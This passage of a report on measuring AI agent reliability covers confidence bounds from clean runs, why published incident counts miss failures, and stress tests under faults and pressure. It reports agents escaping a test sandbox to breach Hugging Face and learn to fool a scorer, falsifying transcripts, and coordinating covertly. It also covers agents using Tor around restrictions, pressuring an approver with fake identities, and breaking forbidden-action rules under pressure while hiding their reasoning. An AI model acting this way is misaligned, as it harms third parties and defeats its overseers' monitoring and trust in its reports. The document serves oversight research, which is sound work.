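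For a monitor with about 900 billion clean decisions behind it, the number of clean decisions needed after a failure is around 10 trillion if the calculation accounts for the type of failure. A calculation that uses only the total number of failures gives about a thousandth of that. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would almost never make this type of error, no number of clean decisions is enough, because the failure is then overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad.

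Using the worst prior therefore does not make a claim cautious if the data omit something important. For example, "one database failure" could mean that an agent deleted records without approval or that it refused to delete them despite having approval. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest. An operator can avoid the problem by logging which requirement each failed run broke, and how.

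### Carrying a record across versions

Salako and Muhammad's results apply only between significant software updates, unless a more general model accounts for the change. For an AI agent, the time between updates may be short. Even a repair can invalidate a record. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time.

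Some of the old record still counts if the operator has reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version had at least a 97.4% chance of completing its next 10,000 runs without a failure, and the operator is 90% confident that the update did no harm, regardless of how reliable the old version was. Before its first run, the new version then has at least a 0.9 × 97.4%, or about 88%, chance of doing the same, even if a harmful update would make failure certain. Runs without a failure can raise this lower bound. But ten such updates in quick succession, with independent risks, would leave the operator only 35% confident that none of them had done harm.

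Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, whose research Salako and Muhammad summarise, show that a system's operation before a change can strengthen claims about it when it has had few runs since. Their argument relies on prior confidence that the system is fault-free, the belief an agent's operator will find hardest to defend.

The size of an update is a poor guide to its risk. For example, one of the changes behind the complaints about Claude Code was an added instruction to keep answers short. Running the old and new versions on the same difficult tasks would be more informative, because a large increase in the failure rate could show up within a few dozen runs.

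## What do incident counts leave out?

A published count of incidents leaves out many of an agent's failures, because it includes only those that somebody found, took seriously and chose to disclose. The count can therefore rise or fall a lot without any change in the agent.

### From a failure to a published incident

After a failure happens, a person or a program must notice it. Somebody must then class it as an incident, report it to whoever keeps the records, and decide to publish it. If an agent completes N runs with failure rate F, the expected number of published incidents is

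N × F × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄

where s₁ is the share of failures that somebody notices, s₂ the share of those classed as incidents, s₃ the share of those reported, and s₄ the share of those published.

Suppose an agent completes a million runs a year, and half the cases that reach each of the last three steps get through it. Only the number of failures and the share noticed change:

| Year | Failures | Share noticed | Noticed | Classed as incidents | Reported | Published |
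|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40% | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 200 | 80% | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

Anyone who saw only the published counts in the last column would get the trend in failures wrong in both the second and third years. In the second year, failures double but the published count halves, perhaps because staff have stopped reading the agent's logs. In the third, failures fall by half but the count quadruples because the operator has installed a better monitor.

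Recent cases show incidents dropping out of the count at every step. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model grading the work did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct.

Whether a failure counts as an incident can depend on how a company classifies failures at the time. According to OpenAI's statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company used to treat misalignment, meaning model behaviour its developers did not want, largely as a research question and described it in research publications, including the system cards that accompany new models. The same failure could therefore have been a research finding one year and an incident the next. Public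 databases also have their own definitions. An entry in the OECD's news monitor, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), mentions breaches at two companies, but the stated reason for its label is that no direct harm had occurred. Under the OECD's definitions, that would make the event a hazard rather than an incident.

Counts can also miss incidents because reports arrive late or get lost. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI agents broke into a government health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and disclosed it on 10 September in an email to a general government inbox, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

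A company may also know about a case without publishing it. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had been leaving each other messages on a German wiki, and that the messages stopped abruptly after visits from sources linked to OpenAI. The outside researchers who found the pages inferred that OpenAI staff had learned of the activity and shut it down. Their evidence is indirect, but the case became public through them, not OpenAI.

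### Correcting for missed failures

An operator who knows how many failures go unnoticed can correct for them. Suppose a monitor catches a share r of failures, known as its recall. If the agent's failure rate is p, each run has a probability p × r of producing a failure that the monitor catches. After n runs with none caught, the rule of three limits p × r, not p, to about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about

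3 / (n × r)

If a monitor catches 30% of failures and flags none in 10,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The uncorrected rule of three would give 3 in 10,000.

| Share of failures caught | Upper bound after 10,000 runs with none seen | Runs needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 90% | 0.033% | about 3,300 |
| 30% | 0.1% | about 10,000 |
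| 10% | 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 1% | 3% | about 300,000 |

The same division works when the monitor has caught a failure. One failure seen in 10,000 runs gives an uncorrected bound of 0.047%, and dividing by 0.3 raises it to about 0.16%.

Recall is itself an estimate, usually made by planting failures and counting how many the monitor finds. The cautious choice is to use its lower confidence limit. If the estimate is 30% but the lower limit is 20%, the bound becomes 0.15%. Combining two 95% limits guarantees only 90% confidence overall, because each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

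An average recall can also hide a type of failure that the monitor never catches. Suppose testers plant equal numbers of unapproved deletions and false reports, and the monitor catches 60% of the deletions and none of the false reports. Its average recall is 30%, but 10,000 runs without an alarm put no limit on the rate of false reports. The 1 in 1,000 bound based on that average would be valid only if the two kinds of failure were equally common in use. Calculating a separate bound for each requirement is safer.

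### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into software through a specified weakness. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a tool for installing software. It said they had then broken into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get test solutions. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies' teams made contact.

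This failure happened in a test, not in ordinary use, although OpenAI and others call it an incident. It is useful here because several groups later reviewed the logs, and their findings kept changing the count.

The first change was in the number of agents. Observers had believed that one or two took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, puts the number at about 700. These were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up in OpenAI's software store.

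OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. No more precise figure was published, so the agents on the message board made up between 1% and 6% of the total. Even an exact percentage would be hard to apply elsewhere, because the agents recruited one another. Many had also received accidentally impossible tasks, and those agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat.

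Wijk and colleagues also revised OpenAI's first account of the motive, which had the models seeking test solutions. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue, and later as a result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

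Even this review was incomplete. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, excluding earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and its data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts examined, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record to make it appear that they had run a different command. A monitor that relies on transcripts may therefore catch a smaller share of incidents in the runs where an agent has something to hide.

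Some people at OpenAI had seen warnings before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff let the evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June, and that one team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In those cases the monitoring had worked, but the warnings were lost when staff had to decide what they meant.

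### What the log review did to the count

A week after the first announcement, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and "a few" more in other evaluations. In September, outside researchers identified at least 12 more websites where agents seemingly built by OpenAI had acted without permission (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). A week later, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had a new internal process for reporting such problems.

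One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The number kept rising as teams searched old logs, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) gives the number of organisations OpenAI had notified by 26 September, rather than the number of incidents. On the same day, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

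| Date in 2026 | Count | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | about 700 | agents that attacked Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
| Mid-September | roughly two dozen | incidents OpenAI had found | Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post |
| 26 September | over 100 | organisations OpenAI had notified | TechSpot |
| 26 September | tens of thousands | problematic episodes under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic | Mills |
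| 16 October | 19 | incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page | Forlini |

These figures differ because they count different things. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the whole attack on Hugging Face. Mills's total includes unsuccessful attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Mills also points out that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If 5% of 400,000 runs contained something problematic, those runs alone would account for 20,000 episodes.

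The trend in incident counts also depends on which date is used. According to Forlini, most of the 19 published incidents happened in May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. A chart by publication date would show a surge in September and October, while one by date of occurrence would show a peak in late spring, before the Hugging Face attack.

The second chart is closer to the truth, but its apparent fall after June has two possible explanations. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should prevent many such failures. Later failures have also had less time to be discovered. One could compare months after the same delay, for example June's failures known by the end of August with August's known by the end of October. That requires an equally thorough search both times, but OpenAI had extended its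 monitoring in the meantime.

Other companies' counts rose for a similar reason. The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic, Google and Meta to search for similar behaviour, and all three told Reuters or the public that they had found it. The lack of earlier reports from these companies was weak evidence that their agents behaved better.

### Criteria that miss incidents

Searching for more incidents does not help if the rules for escalating a case exclude what the search finds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies eight escalation criteria to ten incidents, in areas that include cyberattacks, psychological harm and groups of interacting agents. Whether the criteria work depends on definitions, the available data and the rule that triggers escalation, in that order. If a definition covers only events that caused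 harm, for instance, there may be no data on harmless escapes, and then they cannot trigger escalation.

The study finds weaknesses of this kind in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. One is that assessors consider each incident separately and so miss harm that accumulates. An example could be what OpenAI calls "agent spam", which *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes as posts that agents leave on other people's sites and that the owners may have to clean up. Thousands of these posts might justify a report to a regulator, even though a single one hardly would.

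Another weakness is that the rules are designed for separate events, whereas some harms, such as the psychological effects of talking to AI systems, are continuous. For these, the study uses an approach from financial services of setting a tolerable level in advance and monitoring whether the system stays within it. For example, an operator might accept invented results in 5 of every 10,000 runs and escalate when the rate exceeds that, even if no single case looks serious.

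The researchers already knew about all ten test incidents, so the exercise can show what kinds of incident the criteria miss, but not what share of all incidents they miss.

### A catalogue without a rate

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR began the collection for a risk assessment in February and March 2026. The cases came from these places:

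| Where METR found them | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that asked not to be named | 2 |

METR did not select the incidents at random. It judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and kept only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. For the public cases, an AI agent searched documents, and METR included the cases that were described in enough detail.

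A catalogue like this is good evidence of what agents can do, since one well-documented case shows that a behaviour is possible. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its intended scope and deceived someone or tried to avoid detection. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Operators therefore can't assume that agents never conceal their mistakes.

But the catalogue gives no failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs the cases came from or how many similar cases are missing. It doesn't support comparisons between companies either. Anthropic accounts for seven times as many of the public cases as OpenAI, which may only mean that Anthropic published more detail.

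METR also observes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is reassuring about these 44, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in any catalogue. METR writes that it cannot rule out "much more severe incidents" that companies did not report or did not catch.

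### A result with a denominator

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published an incident count that includes the total number of runs. In July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated computer networks and asked them to solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, but that person refused.

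Ten of 122 is 8.2%, and the exact 95% interval, with 2.5% on each side, runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. AISI's breakdown of the actions also allows a calculation for each model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
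| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The count also depends on the unit chosen. AISI counted 19 actions in the 10 runs, most of them from one sustained line of activity, and the AI Incident Database combines them all into one entry.

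The 8.2% is a failure rate under severe stress, so the rate in ordinary use is likely to be different. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI says it does not yet know how likely the behaviour is in other conditions. Anthropic's figure for its Opus 5.5 model, which Mills cites, has the same limitation. The model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way.

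AISI could easily have recorded no failures, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, only after the security team noticed unusual traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One agent was using Tor to get around restrictions. If nobody had noticed the traffic, the 122 apparently clean runs would have given an upper bound of 2.4% on the failure rate, less than a third of the rate the review found. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

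### What a usable report records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes do not provide enough information to understand agents' incidents. They recommend what reports should include, and what developers should keep for investigators. To say anything about a failure rate, a report needs at least the following, most of which AISI's account provides:

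| Item | In AISI's case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 122 runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5 | Without it there is no rate |
| Version | The models' names, and the fact that their filters were off | A rate for one configuration may not apply to another |
| Conditions | Open internet, hard tasks, some faulty prompts | They determine which failure rate the count estimates |
| Means of detection | A network alert, then a review of every run | It indicates how many failures the count may have missed |
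| Dates | Actions from 25 to 28 July, discovery on 28 July | They separate a rise in failures from a rise in searching |

The report should also name the requirement the agent broke and the unit of the count, such as runs or actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more demanding proposal from METR, which wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data.

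Exposure is the item most likely to be missing, because people write reports about failures and seldom about ordinary runs. An operator has to record ordinary runs too, and keep those records long enough to check them when a failure is discovered late. OpenAI learned of some of its June failures only in August or September. A company that deleted its ordinary logs after 30 days could still learn of such a failure from an outsider, but it could no longer check how many other runs had failed the same way.

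## How are agents tested under faults, changed conditions and pressure?

In a stress test, the tester creates the difficult conditions and counts every run. An operator might wait years to see twenty tasks in which a database query unexpectedly returns nothing, but could set up twenty such tasks in an afternoon.

Without an attacker who adapts to the agent, the tester can plan the whole test in advance.

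### Building the test

The tester starts by listing conditions the agent may meet, which can be drawn from logs, suppliers' notices of software changes and incidents involving similar agents. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) lists tool faults such as timeouts, request limits, truncated data, changed formats, out-of-date data and empty results. For an agent that manages customer records, the tester might add reworded requests, very long tasks and urgent deadlines. Each test also needs a stated requirement, such as that the agent deletes nothing without approval.

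The next step is to vary one condition at a time. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that alters one tool response, holds the others constant, and compares the result with a run without the change. However, an agent may behave differently even when nothing has changed. When Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran the same tasks twice without any fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The tester therefore has to repeat the runs with and without the fault and compare the failure rates.

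The software that injects faults needs checking too. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), it has a "null injector" setting that passes every tool response through unchanged. If the agent fails more often with this setting than without the software, the software is disturbing the agent.

Combinations come afterwards. An agent may handle a timeout by waiting and trying again, which works well until there is also a deadline. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose there are five conditions, each of which can be absent or present at one of three levels, and the tester wants 20 runs of each setting:

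| Plan | Settings | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline and one condition at a time | 16 | 320 |
| The same, plus every pair of conditions | 106 | 2,120 |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 20,480 |

A tester who can't afford every pair can choose those most likely to occur together, such as slow tools and an urgent deadline.

The tester also raises the intensity of each condition gradually. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) increases the probability of a fault at each tool step from 0 to 0.5, in increments of 0.1. It uses the same random seeds for every method, so the faults match. The same setting produces more faults in longer tasks. At a probability of 0.1 per step, a three-step task has a 27% chance of at least one fault and a twenty-step task has an 88% chance, so a tester who mixes short and long tasks should plot them separately.

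### Gradual degradation and sudden collapse

Plotting the share of runs that fail against the intensity of the stress gives a response curve. Here are invented results for two agents, C and D, with 50 runs at each level:

| Fault probability per step | C's failures | D's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 0.1 | 3 (6%) | 1 (2%) |
| 0.2 | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
| 0.3 | 9 (18%) | 2 (4%) |
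| 0.4 | 13 (26%) | 24 (48%) |
| 0.5 | 17 (34%) | 46 (92%) |

C gets worse gradually, while D performs well up to 0.3 and then collapses. A tester who stopped at 0.3 would prefer D. D may even be the right choice for an operator who is sure faults will never become more frequent, but it would give almost no warning if they did. C's failures would rise early enough for a monitor to detect.

Gupta defines the critical threshold as the point where reliability drops below an acceptable level. If the operator can accept failures in 10% of runs, C's threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and D's between 0.3 and 0.4. Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of C's threshold, since 6 failures in 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 5% to 24%. The threshold for D is much easier to locate because D's failure rate rises steeply, and further tests at 0.33 and 0.36 would narrow it down.

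Published tests often use too few levels of stress to show how success changes as stress increases. Gupta measured agents built on two models under three degrees of rewording. For agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% with the original wording (5 failures in 160 runs) to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording (19 failures in 160 runs). These runs covered only 20 tasks. Gupta tested faults at only two levels, none and 0.2, which is too few to tell a steady decline from a collapse.

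### Faults that give no error message

The kind of fault can matter more than its frequency. Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. Some trials had no fault, and the rest had one each. Three of the four fault types gave the agent an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool appeared to work but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

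Agents treated the tool result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. The 58.8% overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Telling agents to check each tool result didn't improve detection. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts from the same family, but they changed their plans more often and recovered about equally well.

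Recovery here meant reaching the same final state as the model's own clean run. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the recovery rate, to 39.9%, compared with 63.3% agreement between two clean runs. Wrong values had no clear effect, but this measure covers only the state of the simulated systems, so an agent that gave the user a wrong figure could still count as recovered.

*AgentCheck* likewise found that faults in the data, not crashes, were the main weakness across five agent configurations. A test with only timeouts could therefore make an agent look far more robust than it is. An unexpectedly empty database result, like the one in the usual account of the Replit deletion, is a silent fault because the query itself succeeds.

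A fair test also has to record what the agent could have known. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way even though the agent had different information. A later tool call may reveal the correct value in time in one run, but too late or not at all in the other. If the value never appears, a failure is little evidence of how careful the agent was, and a success may be luck.

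### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues combined several of these tests in a study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They measured four dimensions, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is how similar repeated runs of a task are in their outcomes, the steps taken and the resources used.
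- **Robustness** is how well performance holds up under tool faults, changed interfaces and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability** is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- **Safety** depends on how often the agent breaks constraints and how severe the violations are.

For each kind of stress, robustness is the ratio

R = min(accuracy under stress / baseline accuracy, 1)

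An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 72% under faults scores 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under stress, which may happen by chance.

Outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task whose runs were not unanimous, an error that Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains and corrects.

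The study used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customers' requests to an airline. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but earlier research had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. They also tested:

- five rewordings of each task, written by GPT-4o to imitate real users, with typos and abbreviations;
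- changed interfaces, with renamed fields and different formats for dates and times;
- tool faults, which they injected with a probability of 0.2 per call.

Across the 15 agents, Princeton's tracker gives these robustness scores:

| Kind of stress | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changed interface | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

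Most agents handled faults and changed interfaces almost perfectly, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search, and later steps then build on that search.

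Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' runs may vary more because those models have more ways to solve a task.

### How severe were the faults?

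A fault probability of 0.2 sounds severe, but the published procedure retries a faulty call up to three times before returning an error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the chance that a call ends in a lasting fault is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. A task with ten tool calls has an 81% chance of meeting no lasting fault at all.

The remaining faults are also mostly visible, with nine in ten being explicit errors such as timeouts. Incomplete, malformed or empty results therefore affect only about 1 call in 480, and empty results alone affect about 1 in 2,400. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that agents cope with occasional, visible faults, but almost no evidence of how they handle the silent faults that Kraishan's agents often missed.

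The small number of tasks makes the results less certain. On τ-bench, accuracy drops by almost 4 percentage points if an agent goes from always succeeding at a single task to always failing it. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one software set-up per benchmark and acknowledge that other set-ups could give different results.

The ratio can also make weak agents look robust, because it compares each agent with its own baseline. The least accurate agent on the tracker scored 1.00 for robustness to faults, but it completed only 16.7% of its tasks and so had few successes to lose.

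An agent can also appear robust by cheating, because an agent that looks up the answers doesn't need the tools that a tester makes unreliable. A Princeton team found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them and copies of the test on the web, and blocked all three.

### Why safety has a separate score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave out safety because the most serious violations are rare, and an average could hide them. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

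The separate score solves only part of this problem. It is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

where severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The agent in the example scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. An operator needs the number of violations at each level of severity as well as the score.

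On τ-bench, newer models had markedly fewer violations. The most common violations were financial errors, such as refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged the violations, so its mistakes affect these figures.

The robustness ratio also can't measure whether faults make forbidden actions more common, because it counts only completed tasks. To test whether an agent follows a rule against deletions under stress, the operator has to count deletions under each kind of stress.

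### What an average ratio hides

Even for completed tasks, the ratio can conceal large changes. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks in their original wording and in three rewordings:

| Task | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | All four succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | success | success | failure | no |
| 2 | success | failure | success | success | no |
| 3 | success | success | failure | success | no |
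| 4 | failure | success | success | success | no |
| 5 | success | success | success | success | yes |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The agent completes four of the five tasks in every wording, so its robustness ratio is 1.00. But the four tasks change. With each rewording, the agent completes task 4, which it failed in the original wording, and fails a different task that it had completed. It completes only one task in all four wordings, so its worst-case success rate is 20%. An agent that completed the same four tasks in every wording would also have a ratio of 1.00, but its worst-case success rate would be 80%.

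In symbols, worst-case success is

W = (1/T) Σ minⱼ sₜⱼ

where sₜⱼ is 1 if the agent completes task t in wording j, and 0 otherwise. The average suits an operator who wants to know how many requests will succeed when users phrase them in many ways. The worst case is more relevant to a rule that must hold however a user happens to phrase a request.

Worst-case success falls as the tester adds wordings, even if wording has no effect. An agent with a 90% chance of completing any run of any task would complete all four runs of a task only 66% of the time. The tester should therefore also run the original wording four times. If the agent completes 66% of tasks in all four identical runs but only 40% in all four wordings, the 26-point gap is evidence that wording matters.

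### Pressure to break a rule

Agents can also fail when all their tools work as designed. An agent is under pressure when something gives it a reason to break a rule, such as a deadline, scarce resources, repeated failure or a conflicting goal. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites an early example from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, who had GPT-4 act as a trading agent. Under pressure from its manager to perform, the agent made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning from the manager.

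*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) put agents under pressure that increased in steps. It paired each of its 979 scenarios with each of six types of pressure, giving 5,874 tasks. The types were lack of time, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own operation, offers of more power, and weaker oversight. Every scenario offered a safe tool and a harmful one. The agent's instructions explained that either would complete the task, but forbade the harmful one and described its consequences. All the tools were simulated.

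The safe tool always returned an error. If the agent went up to twelve turns without using the harmful tool, it received a message that increased the pressure. It could receive twelve of these messages, and later ones came from more senior people. The run ended when the agent used the harmful tool or reached the end of the final pressure level.

Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models. These are the shares of scenarios in which some of them used the harmful tool:

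| Model | No pressure messages | Up to twelve messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the rule at almost the same rate, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash broke it more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking can also reverse. Without pressure, o3-mini broke the rule about four times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but under pressure it did so less than half as often. Newer models may behave differently, but the comparison is direct evidence that models with similar results under easier conditions can respond very differently to stress.

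The models also differed in how quickly they failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly reached its maximum violation rate by the fourth level, while GPT-4o's rate rose much more steadily. In scenarios where the models eventually used the harmful tool, GPT-4o did so at level 5.8 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro at level 1.1.

However, these curves don't isolate the effect of each message, because the agent kept its full history. By level eight it had received seven earlier messages and possibly dozens of errors. The curves are also cumulative, so they can't fall. Starting separate runs at each level would show whether a severe message has the same effect on its own.

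On average, the models correctly answered that the harmful tool was off limits in more than 99% of scenarios, so asking them about the rule would not have revealed that they often broke it under pressure. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, the average violation rate under pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

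### When breaking rules looks like better performance

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, compared agents under low and high pressure in tasks where a rule stood in the way of the goal. In one case, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using air travel, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After checking the alternatives, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the task wasn't urgent, the agent also found no permitted way to reach the goal, but it refused to break the rule.

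With GPT-4o, the average share of constraints the agent satisfied fell from 71.1% under low pressure to 54.5% under high pressure. But its rate of reaching the goal rose from 60.9% to 69.0%, because a run counted as a success even if the agent broke a constraint. An operator who measured only completed tasks would conclude that pressure had improved the agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, got worse on both measures.

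Neither repeating the rules prominently nor asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan reduced the drop in compliance. Separating the agent's planning component from the urgent messages helped a little with GPT-4o and more with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose drop shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points.

An experiment in *EAIR* (2026) illustrates two mistakes to avoid when designing such tests. Groups of agents handled customers' complaints under a $40 quarterly cap on compensation, with mild or strong pressure to meet performance targets. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 episodes. Average payments were $71.96 under strong pressure, but already $62.83 under mild pressure. When most runs fail at the lowest level of pressure, a higher level can't raise the failure rate much. The strong version also changed the wording, the dashboard and the manager's warnings together, so the experiment can't isolate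 the effect of any one of them.

In 47 of the 48 episodes, several agents made payments that were each within the individual limit but together exceeded the cap. A test that checked each payment separately would have found nothing wrong with them.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

PropensityBench gives agents a safe tool that never works and a forbidden one that always does, and sends increasingly urgent messages without offering another way to finish. Few real jobs are like this, so the average violation rate of 46.9% is not an estimate of how often agents break rules in deployment.

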